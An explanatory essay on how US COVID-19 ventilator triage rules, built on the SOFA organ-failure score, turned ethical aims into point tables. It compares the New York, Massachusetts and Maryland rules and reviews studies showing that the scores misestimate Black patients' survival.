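# How COVID-19 triage rules turned disputed values into scores, and what that shows for allocation algorithms

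## What crisis triage rules are and how COVID-19 brought them into use

A crisis triage rule is a written procedure for ranking patients when a hospital has too few ventilators, intensive care beds or other life-saving resources for everyone who needs them. Emergency departments sort patients every day, usually by urgency, so that the sickest go first. A crisis rule can reverse that order by moving patients down the list if treatment would probably not save them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states and hospitals wrote or rewrote dozens of these rules, most of them as tables of points. A clinician adds up the points for each factor, and in the rules discussed here a lower total (the priority score) means earlier access. People worked out most of the scores by hand, and many hospitals never used their rules to refuse anyone care.

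Triage rules are usually part of a larger plan, which officials call crisis standards of care, for how care changes when need exceeds what hospitals can supply. The plan also covers things like legal protection for staff and palliative care for patients who do not get the scarce resource.

### Three levels of care, and a change of aim

US planners divide hospital care into three levels, which the physicians John Hick and Dan Hanfling set out in the National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on Crisis Standards of Care for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a letter to the federal health department dated 28 March. Conventional care is everyday service. Contingency care begins when demand for staff, equipment or drugs starts to exceed supply; hospitals change how they work but still aim for functionally equivalent care. Crisis care begins when they can no longer provide equivalent care. In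 the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), intensive care patients are placed in surgical recovery rooms at the contingency level, while at the crisis level staff treat patients in classrooms and may move a life-sustaining machine from one patient to another. Planners want hospitals to try substitution, conservation and reuse before anyone ranks patients for a ventilator.

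Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the committee responsible for the National Academies letter, explained in its covering note why a crisis changes the aim of care. When supplies suffice, the best care for each patient is also the best care for the group, because the group's outcome is the sum of the individual outcomes. When supplies are scarce, this no longer holds. If two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor who secures it for one takes it from the other. Loyalty to a single patient cannot determine who should get it, because each patient's doctor has the same loyalty. Planners therefore ask which allocation would do most for the group, and many of them give the decision to someone other than the treating doctor.

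The Institute of Medicine (2009), now the National Academy of Medicine, held that this change leaves medical ethics intact. Clinicians always owe each patient the best care they can reasonably give. A disaster changes the situation, and its committee thought that under catastrophic scarcity clinicians could rightly prefer the patients most likely to benefit.

That last step involves most of the moral judgment, and there are other ways to decide. A lottery gives every patient an equal chance. Treating patients in order of arrival requires no ranking, and hospitals default to it when nobody has written a rule. Cleveland Manchanda, Sanky and Appel (2020), in *Crisis Standards of Care in the USA*, argued against first-come, first-served because it can give a ventilator to someone far less likely to survive than the next person to arrive, and because it favours people who know to come early, can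 leave work and can travel to a less crowded hospital.

Planners who accept the change of aim can still interpret "best for the group" differently. New York's planners counted the patients who would survive the immediate illness. Massachusetts's planners also counted life-years, the years that patients could expect to live if saved.

### The SOFA score

Nearly all the planners who used a scoring system to estimate who would survive chose the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the grades, so totals run from 0 (no organ dysfunction) to 24 (the worst possible). The table below is a slightly simplified version of the original scale in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*.

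| Organ system and measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen supplied (mmHg) | over 400 | 400 or less | 300 or less | 200 or less, with breathing support | 100 or less, with breathing support |
| Blood clotting: platelets (thousands per mm³) | over 150 | 150 or less | 100 or less | 50 or less | 20 or less |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | over 12 |
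| Circulation: blood pressure and the drugs that support it | normal pressure | mean pressure under 70 mmHg | low-dose dopamine, or dobutamine | moderate doses of stronger support | high doses |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL), or low urine output at the top grades | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | over 5 |

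For example, a patient on breathing support with an oxygen ratio of 150 gets 3 points. A mean blood pressure of 65 without drugs adds 1 point, and a creatinine of 2.5 adds 2. Platelets, bilirubin and alertness are normal and add none, so the total is 6.

Five of the six rows are scored mainly from blood tests, a bedside examination or urine output. Above grade 1, though, points in the circulation row depend on which drugs the doctors have chosen and at what dose, so two equally ill patients in different hospitals can score differently. Intensive care researchers proposed an updated version, SOFA-2, in 2025, partly because several parts of the old score no longer matched current treatment, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*.

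A working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine devised SOFA at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996. According to the review *The SOFA score*, the group wanted an objective way to describe how organ failure develops over time. It did not design the score to predict outcomes, though its members acknowledged that any such measure must bear some relation to the risk of death. The score was not meant for rationing either. A later study in 16 countries confirmed that the total score was linked to survival, and researchers began using SOFA to predict outcomes.

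Triage planners went further and used SOFA to compare individual patients. A score that separates high-risk groups from low-risk groups may still poorly predict which of two patients will live. Hick and Hanfling warned in the National Academies letter that SOFA had predicted individual survival poorly, especially in patients whose main problem was respiratory failure, and judged it unfit for excluding COVID-19 patients from critical care. Many states had already built their triage plans around it.

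### Planning for influenza, 2007 to 2015

Most of the triage framework predates COVID-19 by more than a decade. In March 2007, amid alarm over an avian influenza strain, New York officials released the New York State Department of Health's *Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (2007) for public comment. They had written it with the state's Task Force on Life and the Law, a standing panel of doctors, lawyers, clergy and scholars. Powell, Christ and Birkhead explained in *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster* that the plan allowed hospitals to withdraw ventilators from patients as well as withhold them.

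In *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, Han and Koch (2020), two members of the Task Force's staff, gave three reasons why buying more ventilators was not a solution: hospitals would still lack trained staff to run them, different hospitals used different models, and most hospitals leased their ventilators because owning them cost too much.

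The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 led the federal health department to request a national framework from the Institute of Medicine. A committee produced it after a single four-day meeting and acknowledged that the timetable had limited the evidence it could consider. The framework defined crisis standards of care as a substantial change in usual health care operations, forced by a pervasive or catastrophic disaster and formally declared by a state government. The declaration triggers special legal powers and protections for staff who allocate scarce resources. The committee asked states for plans with an ethical grounding, public engagement, legal assurances, clear triggers and evidence-based clinical procedures, but left them to choose the scores and cut-offs. The Institute published further reports in 2012, on organising the response, and in 2013, on recognising when to move from one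 level of care to the next.

New York meanwhile reworked its draft. The Task Force held 13 focus groups around the state in 2011 and convened a clinical panel, and the outcome was the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). The procedure for adults has three steps:

1. The triage officer sets aside patients with conditions that bring immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment.
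2. The officer turns each remaining patient's SOFA score into a colour. Scores up to 7 are red, with the highest access; 8 to 11 are yellow; 12 and above are blue, the lowest. Green marks patients who can wait or go home.
3. Staff repeat the score after 48 and 120 hours on the ventilator, and every 48 hours after that. A patient who improves enough keeps the machine. One who does not may lose it.

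When several red patients need the same ventilator, a lottery determines who gets it. The officer may not compare patients with one another and must judge each by that patient's own score and progress.

The 2015 revision also settled several disputes that returned in 2020. The Task Force defined survival as surviving the present illness, because bias and opinions about quality of life could influence longer forecasts. It removed dialysis from the exclusion list, since needing dialysis does not predict death in the short term. The rule would apply to people who live permanently on a ventilator only if they went to an acute care hospital. Han and Koch conceded that this might deter some of them from going.

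### Spring 2020

Hospitals already had these materials when COVID-19 arrived. Early in the year, in the National Academy of Medicine's *Duty to Plan* (2020), specialists in disaster medicine urged health systems to prepare, though they acknowledged that nobody could yet predict the epidemic's course. By late March New York City had about 5 per cent of the world's cases, and planners elsewhere were adapting New York State's guidelines. Massachusetts issued its plan on 7 April, after advice from a committee of sixteen, mostly hospital doctors and ethicists. Clinicians, politicians and disability activists objected, and the state revised the plan within two weeks.

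Cleveland Manchanda and colleagues searched for every state's plan that April and found 29 by 3 May. Officials had written or updated 15 of the 29 in 2020, though only eight dealt specifically with COVID-19. Twenty-one plans had explicit rules for allocating critical care, and all 21 used SOFA or a modified version of it. The plans commonly excluded patients with very little chance of survival, sorted the rest by severity into priority groups, most often four, and reassessed them over time. They differed in other respects. Ten states had exclusion criteria, and 15 of the 21 plans with explicit rules counted long-term illness against a patient. Ten of the 29 plans allowed some preference for health care or other essential workers, but six of those did not specify how it should work.

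A second team reached a different count in the same weeks. In *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) counted 26 states with guidance on ventilators as of 10 May, excluding drafts and documents without the state health department's involvement. The teams sometimes classified the same state differently. For example, Cleveland Manchanda and colleagues, reading a 2012 document, listed Michigan among the states that left triage to local institutions, while Piscitello and colleagues recorded exclusion criteria and a SOFA ranking there. The number of states with a rule therefore depends on the date and on what counts as a rule.

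Piscitello and colleagues also showed how the variation could affect a patient. If the person with a SOFA score of 6 also had a condition likely to cause death within a year, they would have had high priority for a ventilator in New York but only intermediate priority in neighbouring Pennsylvania. None of the 26 guidelines mentioned testing whether the rule worked as intended, and none contained an explicit plan for the state to check how hospitals used it. Thirteen reported that community members had helped write them.

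Hospitals were less prepared than states. *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic at U.S. Hospitals* (2020) surveyed directors of academic bioethics programmes, and 67 replied (92 per cent). Thirty-six of their hospitals had no policy yet. Hospitals without an ethics programme were probably no better prepared. Among 26 distinct policies, 21 used a scoring system, and 20 of those relied on a version of SOFA. Nearly all the policies listed benefit to the patient as a criterion, half listed age and nine included a lottery. Half called for triage decisions to be made by people with no part in the patient's care. Only two required hospitals to hide ethically irrelevant facts about patients from the triage team.

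States kept working on their triage rules for years. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, found state-endorsed, step-by-step procedures in 32 states in June 2023. During their search, which began in November 2021, ten states revised their procedures and two removed theirs from public view.

### How much a computer did

Under most of these rules, a person scored patients using a table. In New York's plan, the attending doctor examines the patient and supplies the data, and a triage officer or committee, who never meets the patient, uses it to look up the colour. Piscitello and colleagues found that 15 of the 26 state guidelines recommended a triage committee and that the other 11 did not discuss who should decide.

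A computer can instead calculate the score from electronic records. For their study *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) computed SOFA this way for 111,885 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015. They used the worst value recorded within 24 hours before or after admission and counted missing values as normal. Counting missing values as normal is standard practice, but under a triage rule it can make a patient with an unrecorded test look healthier and so receive higher priority.

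The far end of the range is a formula that takes in data on everyone and returns a ranked list. Some hospitals used one to rank staff for the first COVID-19 vaccines. For ventilators, the clearest example is a simulation. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) programmed eight allocation strategies and ran them on the records of 2,365 patients whom a New York City health system had put on ventilators in spring 2020. For most strategies, the program reassessed patients at ten o'clock each simulated morning and assigned or withdrew ventilators. The researchers still had to read charts by hand to decide whether a patient's heart or lung disease was severe enough to count.

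Automating a triage rule changes who can notice a mistake before it reaches a patient, but not the value judgments in the rule. A cut-off between scores of 7 and 8 reflects the same judgment whether a triage officer reads it off a card or a program applies it.

### Plans that stayed on paper

States had to activate their plans formally, and in some the procedure was long. Colorado's had ten steps, according to the review *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*. Chrisco, Williams and colleagues (2022) noted in *Burn-Specific Triage Guidelines in State-Based Crisis Standards of Care* that several states activated crisis standards. Many hospitals never reached that point. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* covers 22 hospitals in the Midwest from March 2020 to March 2022. Some added intensive care beds during the first waves, but none activated a crisis protocol or ran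 out of ventilators. In Washington State, triage teams practised on simulated cases, and Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022) studied the participants' views of the exercise in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*.

Much of the evidence about how the rules would have treated people is therefore indirect. Researchers apply a rule to the records of patients who did receive care and work out which of them would have been turned away.

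## How ethical aims were turned into points

Piscitello and colleagues noted that doctors, ethicists, medical societies and state officials largely agreed in 2020 that scarce ventilators should do the greatest good for the greatest number of people. That phrase doesn't specify what counts as good or whether anything besides the total should matter, and in the point systems the answers to those questions became numbers in a table.

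### Aims that conflict

To save the most lives, New York's planners looked only at the chance of surviving the present illness, so someone with two years to live counted the same as someone with forty. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's triage plan for the university's six medical campuses, has the same aim. The group left out life-years, quality of life and social value because judgements about them may be biased.

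Saving the most life-years is a different aim from saving the most lives, because a patient's expected life-years are the chance of surviving multiplied by the years that would follow. *Who Should Receive Life Support During a Public Health Emergency?* (White, Katz and colleagues, 2009) criticised existing recommendations as narrowly utilitarian because they relied mainly on the chance of survival to hospital discharge. It called for several ethical principles to guide the decision.

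Other aims do not involve maximising a total. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* lists equal treatment, priority to the worst off and social usefulness alongside the maximising aims. Equal treatment means a lottery or a queue. Priority to the worst off usually means treating the sickest first, which conflicts with saving the most lives because the sickest patients are often the least likely to survive. The worst off could also be the people who have lived the fewest years, in which case a dying 25-year-old has a stronger claim than a dying 75-year-old, whatever their chances of survival.

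Giving priority for social usefulness can be justified in two different ways. A nurse who recovers quickly can return to saving others, and a nurse who caught the virus at work took a risk for everyone else, so society owes her something in return. Only the second reason supports priority for a nurse who caught the virus at work and will be too ill to return during the emergency.

Early in the pandemic, Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and colleagues combined several of these aims in an influential paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, an article on rationing machines that oxygenate blood outside the body, summarises the paper's recommendations relevant to those machines. Hospitals should save more lives and more years of life, even if that means taking a ventilator or bed from one patient to give it to another.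 They should give health care workers priority for their instrumental value (what they can do for the pandemic response), avoid first-come, first-served, and apply the same principles to patients with and without COVID-19.

Principles in this form don't settle how a triage officer should choose between a patient with a better chance of surviving and one with more years ahead. The officer needs to know how much of one advantage makes up for how much of the other.

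### From a model policy to a state rule

In *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency*, a model hospital policy dated 21 March, Douglas White of the University of Pittsburgh set out a points table that combined the chance of surviving the hospital stay with longer-term survival (White, 2020). White and Bernard Lo, a co-author of the 2009 paper, proposed the framework in the journal *JAMA* later that month. On 7 April, Massachusetts issued a statewide rule with the same points table for adults as the Pittsburgh policy. WBUR (2020), a Boston public radio station, reported that the state's guidelines closely followed the *JAMA* proposal.

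White said the framework differed from others in two ways. It counted life-years, because White thought survival to discharge was too narrow an idea of the greatest good. It also had no list of conditions that barred patients from intensive care, because White worried that the public would take such a list to mean that some groups were not worth saving. White proposed keeping everyone eligible and letting the supply of ventilators determine how far down the ranking treatment could go.

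Massachusetts adopted both features. The state also told triage officers to ignore factors that didn't affect how likely a patient was to benefit or by how much, such as race, disability, ability to pay, perceived quality of life, and past or future use of resources. Long-term illness still counted because it affects how many years a patient gains, a distinction that disability advocates soon challenged.

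### The Massachusetts table

Under the rule of 7 April, staff stabilise a critically ill patient as usual, with a temporary ventilator if necessary, and the triage officer tries to finish the assessment within 90 minutes. The officer converts the SOFA score into 1 to 4 points. A major long-term condition, one that substantially affects long-term survival, adds 2 points, and a severe one, with death likely within a year, adds 4. The total is the priority score, from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest scores go first.

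The officer then places the patient in a colour group: red for scores of 1 to 3, orange for 4 and 5, and yellow for 6 to 8. The table below lists every possible result for an adult before any adjustment.

| SOFA score | No major condition (+0) | Major condition (+2) | Severe condition (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 (1 point) | 1, red | 3, red | 5, orange |
| 6–9 (2 points) | 2, red | 4, orange | 6, yellow |
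| 10–12 (3 points) | 3, red | 5, orange | 7, yellow |
| Over 12 (4 points) | 4, orange | 6, yellow | 8, yellow |

At least twice a day, hospital leaders and the triage team decide how many colour groups can have intensive care, based on the shortage and how many new patients they expect. In a severe shortage, only red patients get it. The state also accepted that hospitals might sometimes hold resources back during high demand for patients with the best prognoses. An orange patient could then go without intensive care while the hospital kept a machine free for someone who had not yet arrived.

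### Weights as exchange rates

When a planner adds up points for different factors, the weights set how much of one factor offsets another. In Massachusetts, a major condition adds as many points as a rise of two SOFA bands, so a patient with a SOFA score of 4 and a major condition ranks level with a patient who has a score of 11 and no major condition.

A severe condition adds 4 points, while the best and worst SOFA bands differ by only 3, so no improvement in the chance of surviving the hospital stay can offset it. A patient with a SOFA score of 0 who will probably die within a year gets 5 points and ranks behind a patient with a score of 20 and no long-term illness, who gets 4.

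The trade-off between short-term survival and living beyond a year is easier to see in the rule for children, where the state gave survival odds instead of SOFA bands. A child with a 75 to 100 per cent chance of short-term survival gets 1 point, and a child with a chance below 25 per cent gets 4. A condition likely to cause death within a year adds 3. A child with an 80 per cent chance of surviving the illness but less than a year to live therefore scores 4, the same as a child with a 10 per cent chance and no long-term condition. Triage officers were to use clinical judgement in scoring children, so they had more discretion than with the adult table.

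The adult total could in principle be a shorthand for expected life-years, because a sum can stand in for a product. If each point represents the same proportional loss, adding points works like multiplying by a fixed fraction. The sizes of the weights can then be checked against survival data. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, studied 3,707 admissions for mechanical ventilation at a hospital system in Rochester, New York. Survival to discharge was 76 per cent among patients with SOFA scores up to 7, 56 per cent for scores of 8 to 11, and 48 per cent for higher scores.

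Those bands differ from the Massachusetts ones, but suppose, as a round figure, that each higher band in Massachusetts cuts the chance of survival by a fifth. One point then leaves 80 per cent of the expected benefit, 2 points leave 64 per cent and 4 points leave 41 per cent. A 2-point condition should therefore remove about a third of a patient's remaining years, and a 4-point condition about three-fifths. Real conditions on this scale often remove far more. For example, someone who would otherwise have lived another 20 years and now has less than one has lost over 95 per cent of them.

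The Massachusetts weights of 2 and 4 points are a compromise between saving the most lives and saving the most life-years. A planner who cared only about life-years would give terminal illness more points than Massachusetts did, while one who cared only about lives would give no points for a death expected after discharge. Neither White's policy nor the state's document gives a calculation to support the weights.

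The life-years row is also a rough proxy, because it counts illness but not age. An 85-year-old with no major illness gets no points, while a 40-year-old with cancer and nine years to live gets 2, even though the younger patient may well have more years left.

### What the bands discard

A SOFA score can take 25 values, which the Massachusetts bands reduce to four. A patient with a score of 9 gets the same points as one with a score of 6, but different points from one with a score of 10, who may be almost equally ill. Colour groups then merge the point totals, so the red group includes patients with no long-term illness and a SOFA score of 1 or 12, as well as a patient with a score of 5 and advanced heart disease.

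The state partly undid this second merger, but inconsistently. If a hospital cannot treat everyone in a colour group, it ranks those patients by raw priority score. But the section on ties lets each hospital define a tie as either the same score or the same colour group, and age breaks ties. Two hospitals could therefore follow the document and treat different people. A hospital using raw scores would put a 60-year-old with a score of 1 ahead of a 30-year-old with a score of 3, while a hospital that defined a tie as the same colour group would put the 30-year-old first.

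One argument for wide bands is that they treat clinically similar patients alike and keep small, possibly meaningless differences from deciding who lives. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) calculated SOFA scores for the same intensive care admissions from both the first and the worst values in the first 24 hours. The two scores differed for 60 per cent of admissions, and by 2 points or more for 18.6 per cent. A strict ranking on every SOFA point would therefore depend partly on when the measurements were taken.

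Herington and colleagues estimated how many fewer lives a triage rule saves when it groups scores into bands. They repeatedly drew patients at random in groups of twenty, paired them, and ranked each pair by a triage rule. When there was one ventilator for every two patients, the higher-ranked member of each pair got it. The researchers assumed that patients without a ventilator died and that the rest fared as they had in reality. Ranking by the full SOFA score saved about 17 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery, while New York's three bands of the same score saved about 13 more. Both rules used the same score and broke ties by lottery, so the difference of three or four lives per thousand is a fair measure of the effect of New York's bands in that hospital system.

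### Pregnancy and vital work

Massachusetts added one adjustment that White's March policy lacks. It subtracts 2 points from the score of a patient whose pregnancy has reached viability, the stage at which a baby can usually survive outside the womb. Those 2 points equal two SOFA bands, or the number added for a major condition, and the change moves anyone in the orange group up to the red. The state did not explain why it chose 2 points rather than 1 or 3, or what to do with a patient whose score drops from 1 to −1, below the bottom of the published scale.

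People whose tasks are vital to the public health response were to receive "heightened priority", but this priority had no set point value. The state wanted hospitals to read the category broadly enough to include everyone involved in treating patients and maintaining order. White had suggested either subtracting points or using the priority only to break ties. Subtracting 2 points would move a respiratory therapist with a priority score of 5 from orange to red. As a tie-breaker, the job would help only against another patient with the same priority.

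White's summary also gave workers priority only if there was convincing evidence that they would probably recover in time to resume their roles during the crisis, a condition that Massachusetts left out. This condition fits the practical reason for favouring them. Without it, the Massachusetts wording could equally be read as rewarding service, and hospitals could not tell which was intended. White also insisted that no hospital should favour front-line doctors over nurses, respiratory therapists or the maintenance staff who disinfect rooms between patients.

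By contrast, Han and Koch reported that New York's guideline gave no priority to health care workers, first responders or other special groups. The adult scoring section that the Massachusetts Department of Public Health issued on 20 April includes neither the score reduction for pregnancy nor the priority for vital workers.

### Three patients under three rules

An example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose three patients need a ventilator at the same time.

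- Patient A is 30, with a SOFA score of 11 and no other illness.
- Patient B is 72, with a SOFA score of 5, a cancer that counts as a major condition and about three years to live.
- Patient C is 60, with a SOFA score of 5 and an illness likely to cause death within a year.

The April rule has no usable list of major conditions for adults, so B's classification needs checking. The state's text refers to a table of examples, but the reference leads to the children's points table. The appendix does contain scales for dementia, liver disease and heart failure, all of which are on White's March list. White's examples of major conditions include cancer with an expected survival under ten years, moderate dementia, moderately severe chronic lung disease and end-stage kidney disease. B's cancer qualifies with an expected survival of three years, and would still qualify with nine. The 20 April revision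 limited the 2 points to conditions likely to cause death within five years, so B would keep them but a patient with nine years to live would not.

The lists of major and severe conditions also changed between versions. White's March policy counted end-stage kidney disease as major at any age. The version that Wunsch and colleagues used counted it as major in patients under 75 and severe in older ones, so the score for the same diagnosis depended on age.

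The third rule comes from a joint framework by five Maryland health systems, which drew on a five-year project that had asked the public about its values. Ehmann, Zink and colleagues published the framework in *Operational recommendations for scarce resource allocation in a public health crisis* (2020), and the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network developed it into a recommendation for the state in *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2021). In the version that Herington and colleagues simulated, SOFA scores up to 8 get 1 point, 9 to 11 get 2, 12 to 14 get 3 and higher scores get 4. Patients likely to die within a year get 3 more points. Less serious long-term illness adds none, and a lottery breaks ties.

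| Patient | Massachusetts, 7 April 2020 | New York, 2015 | Maryland, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (30, SOFA 11, no other illness) | 3 + 0 = 3, red | yellow | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| B (72, SOFA 5, about three years to live) | 1 + 2 = 3, red | red | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C (60, SOFA 5, death likely within a year) | 1 + 4 = 5, orange | red | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Order | A, B, C | B and C level, then A | B, A, C |

If there is a single ventilator, A gets it in Massachusetts, where A and B have the same score and the tie goes to the younger patient. In New York it goes to B or C by lottery, because the planners did not count either patient's long-term prognosis. In Maryland it goes to B, because the planners counted C's prognosis but not B's.

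The patients' order depends on the aims as much as on the arithmetic. The Rochester survival rates are 56 per cent for A's SOFA band and 76 per cent for B's and C's. If the aim is to save the most lives, B and C come first, as in New York. If the aim is to save the most life-years, B can expect about 2.3 (0.76 × 3) and C less than 0.8, so A comes first if A's life expectancy is above about four years. Massachusetts has the same order, but only because of its tie-breaker. These calculations are rough because the rates don't account for age, which independently predicts survival.

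Small changes in the weights would also change the result. If a major condition added 1 point in Massachusetts, B would go ahead of A without a tie. If it added 3, B would drop into the orange group. The cut-offs matter as well. If A, who has no long-term illness, had a SOFA score of 12 instead of 11, A would keep the same points and stay in the top group in Massachusetts, but would get an extra point in Maryland and fall into the lowest group in New York.

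### Two rules on 40,439 real admissions

Wunsch and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in hospital records. They applied New York's guideline and the original White and Lo framework to 40,439 admissions of patients who received mechanical ventilation in 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The White and Lo framework has the same three priority groups as the Massachusetts rule. New York's published bands assigned no colour to a SOFA score of exactly 7, so the researchers counted it as top priority.

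New York's guideline put 8.9 per cent of admissions in the lowest group, and White and Lo's put 4.3 per cent there. Only 655 admissions, 1.6 per cent of the total, were in the lowest group under both. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two methods agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.20.

The New York and White and Lo rules often placed the same patient at opposite ends of the ranking. Of the 3,612 admissions that New York ranked lowest, White and Lo's points put 1,434, about two in five, in the highest priority group. Of the 1,738 that White and Lo ranked lowest, New York put 580, a third, in the highest. New York's list of excluded conditions, which covered 5.4 per cent of admissions, partly explains the disagreement. The most common was a cardiac arrest that nobody had witnessed or that had not responded to treatment. A patient who had had such an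 arrest could have a low SOFA score and no long-term illness, and so rank near the top on points alone.

Of the patients New York's guideline ranked lowest, 39 per cent survived to leave hospital, as did 56 per cent of those ranked lowest by White and Lo's. New York's guideline was better at identifying patients who would die in hospital, as its aim requires. White and Lo's also gave points for long-term illness, and 17.7 per cent of admissions had a major condition on their list and 8.7 per cent a severe one. Turning away the lowest-priority group would have freed 10.5 per cent of ventilator hours under New York's guideline and 5 per cent under White and Lo's, so in a deep shortage hospitals would have had to refuse patients in higher-priority groups too.

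The study used patients from before COVID-19, and the researchers had to approximate some conditions from the available data. They thought the two rules might agree better on patients with COVID-19, who are a more uniform group, but a crisis rule applies to everyone who needs a ventilator, whatever the cause.

Rules that disagree about individual patients can still produce similar total benefits. In the Rochester simulation, Herington and colleagues found that the rules that saved more lives generally saved more life-years too. Per thousand patients, New York's rule saved roughly 410 more life-years than a lottery and Maryland's roughly 420, while New York's saved about 13 extra lives and Maryland's about 8.5. Maryland's 3 points for patients likely to die within a year therefore brought no clear gain in life-years. However, Maryland's poor showing may partly reflect how the researchers identified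 these patients. They used a summary of recorded diagnoses because no doctor had made a one-year forecast.

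## The survival score and its errors by race

Massachusetts, New York and Maryland divided the SOFA scale at different points, but all three treated equal scores as equal chances of survival. If the score overstates the risk of death for one group of patients, the rule wrongly lowers their priority. Critics warned in 2020 that the rules would disadvantage Black patients, and several research teams tested this against hospital records.

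A survival score can disadvantage a group in three ways, according to *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022), which examined the scores of a Boston-area hospital network. The score may predict wrongly, so that members of the group survive more often than their scores suggest. It may predict correctly for a group whose members arrive sicker, for example because they have had less medical care. Or the people doing the scoring may be biased against the group, consciously or not, and give its members worse scores for the same condition.

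Planners can correct a wrong prediction by changing the formula. If the prediction is right but they object to the result, they have to change the rule's aim or give some patients extra priority instead. If the scoring is biased, they need to change who scores patients and what the scorers can see.

Researchers check a score's predictions with two measures. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is whether predicted death rates match actual ones, overall and within each group. A score can have a high AUC within every group and still be badly calibrated between them. Suppose that 12 per cent of White patients and 8 per cent of Black patients with a score of 6 die, and that at a score of 7 the rates are 15 and 10 per cent. Death rates rise with the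 score in both groups, but a Black patient with a score of 7 gets lower priority than a White patient with a score of 6, despite being more likely to survive.

### Wrong predictions

Miller and colleagues computed SOFA scores for 111,885 intensive care admissions, involving 95,549 patients at 118 US hospitals. They left out groups other than Black and White patients because the numbers were small. Black patients accounted for 16,688 of the admissions. The median SOFA score was 4 for both Black and White patients, though the Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average and had more long-term illness.

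The team sorted these admissions by SOFA score using the bands from the Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland rules. Black and White patients were assigned to the priority groups in almost the same proportions. Under the Pennsylvania bands, 66.9 per cent of Black admissions and 68.0 per cent of White admissions had top priority. Death rates in that group differed more, at 2.7 per cent for Black patients and 3.8 per cent for White patients. The gap in death rates was also 1.1 percentage points under the other two rules.

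The rules cut the scale in different places, so subtracting one rule's counts from another's gives death rates for narrower ranges of scores.

| SOFA score | Black patients who died in hospital | White patients who died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 6–7 | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 15.5% | 16.6% |
| 9–11 | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| 12–14 | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| 15 or more | 60.6% | 68.6% |

At scores up to 8, Black patients died less often than White patients with similar scores. At scores of 9 to 11 they died slightly more often, and at 12 to 14, where there were only 170 Black admissions, death rates were almost equal. When Miller and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, Black patients had lower odds of death in both the highest and the lowest priority groups of all three rules.

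The team then estimated how many Black patients the rules would have wrongly deprioritised. Raising the SOFA cut-off for Black patients by 2 points was enough to equalise the odds of death between the Black and White patients who qualified for treatment. In a severe shortage, with intensive care only for the top group, the higher cut-off would give a place to another 15.6 per cent of Black admissions under the Pennsylvania bands, 9.0 per cent under New York's and 6.5 per cent under Maryland's. In a mild shortage under the Pennsylvania bands, it would affect only 379 Black admissions, or 2.3 per cent, but that was more than half of the 669 in the lowest group.

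The method equalises the average death rate among everyone treated, but a triage officer trying to save the most lives needs to compare the patients near the cut-off. The 15.6 per cent are the Black patients with scores of 6 or 7, of whom 9.4 per cent died. That is less than the rate for White patients with the same scores but more than twice the rate for White patients with scores up to 5. The 379 are the Black patients with scores of 12 or 13, in a range where Black and White patients died about equally often. The estimates therefore show how far the cut-off must move to equalise the averages. The score probably ranked a smaller number of Black patients behind someone with a worse chance of survival.

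Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, studied patients more like those who would compete for ventilators in a pandemic. These Black and White patients were admitted to 27 hospitals with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or with acute respiratory failure. SOFA overestimated deaths among the Black patients and underestimated them among the White patients. In a simulation based on actual deaths, 81.6 per cent of Black patients fell below the top priority group, and 9.4 per cent of all Black patients were wrongly excluded from it. In the Miller study, only about a third of Black patients missed the top group under the Pennsylvania bands, but that study covered every kind of intensive care patient, including many with little organ failure.

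Other intensive care scores have the same problem. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested SOFA alongside two of them, APACHE IVa and OASIS. All three scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, and the error was largest for Black and Hispanic patients. The AUCs varied between groups without any systematic pattern. The study had 166,751 patients, but Miller and colleagues also used one of its two databases, so the two results are not fully independent.

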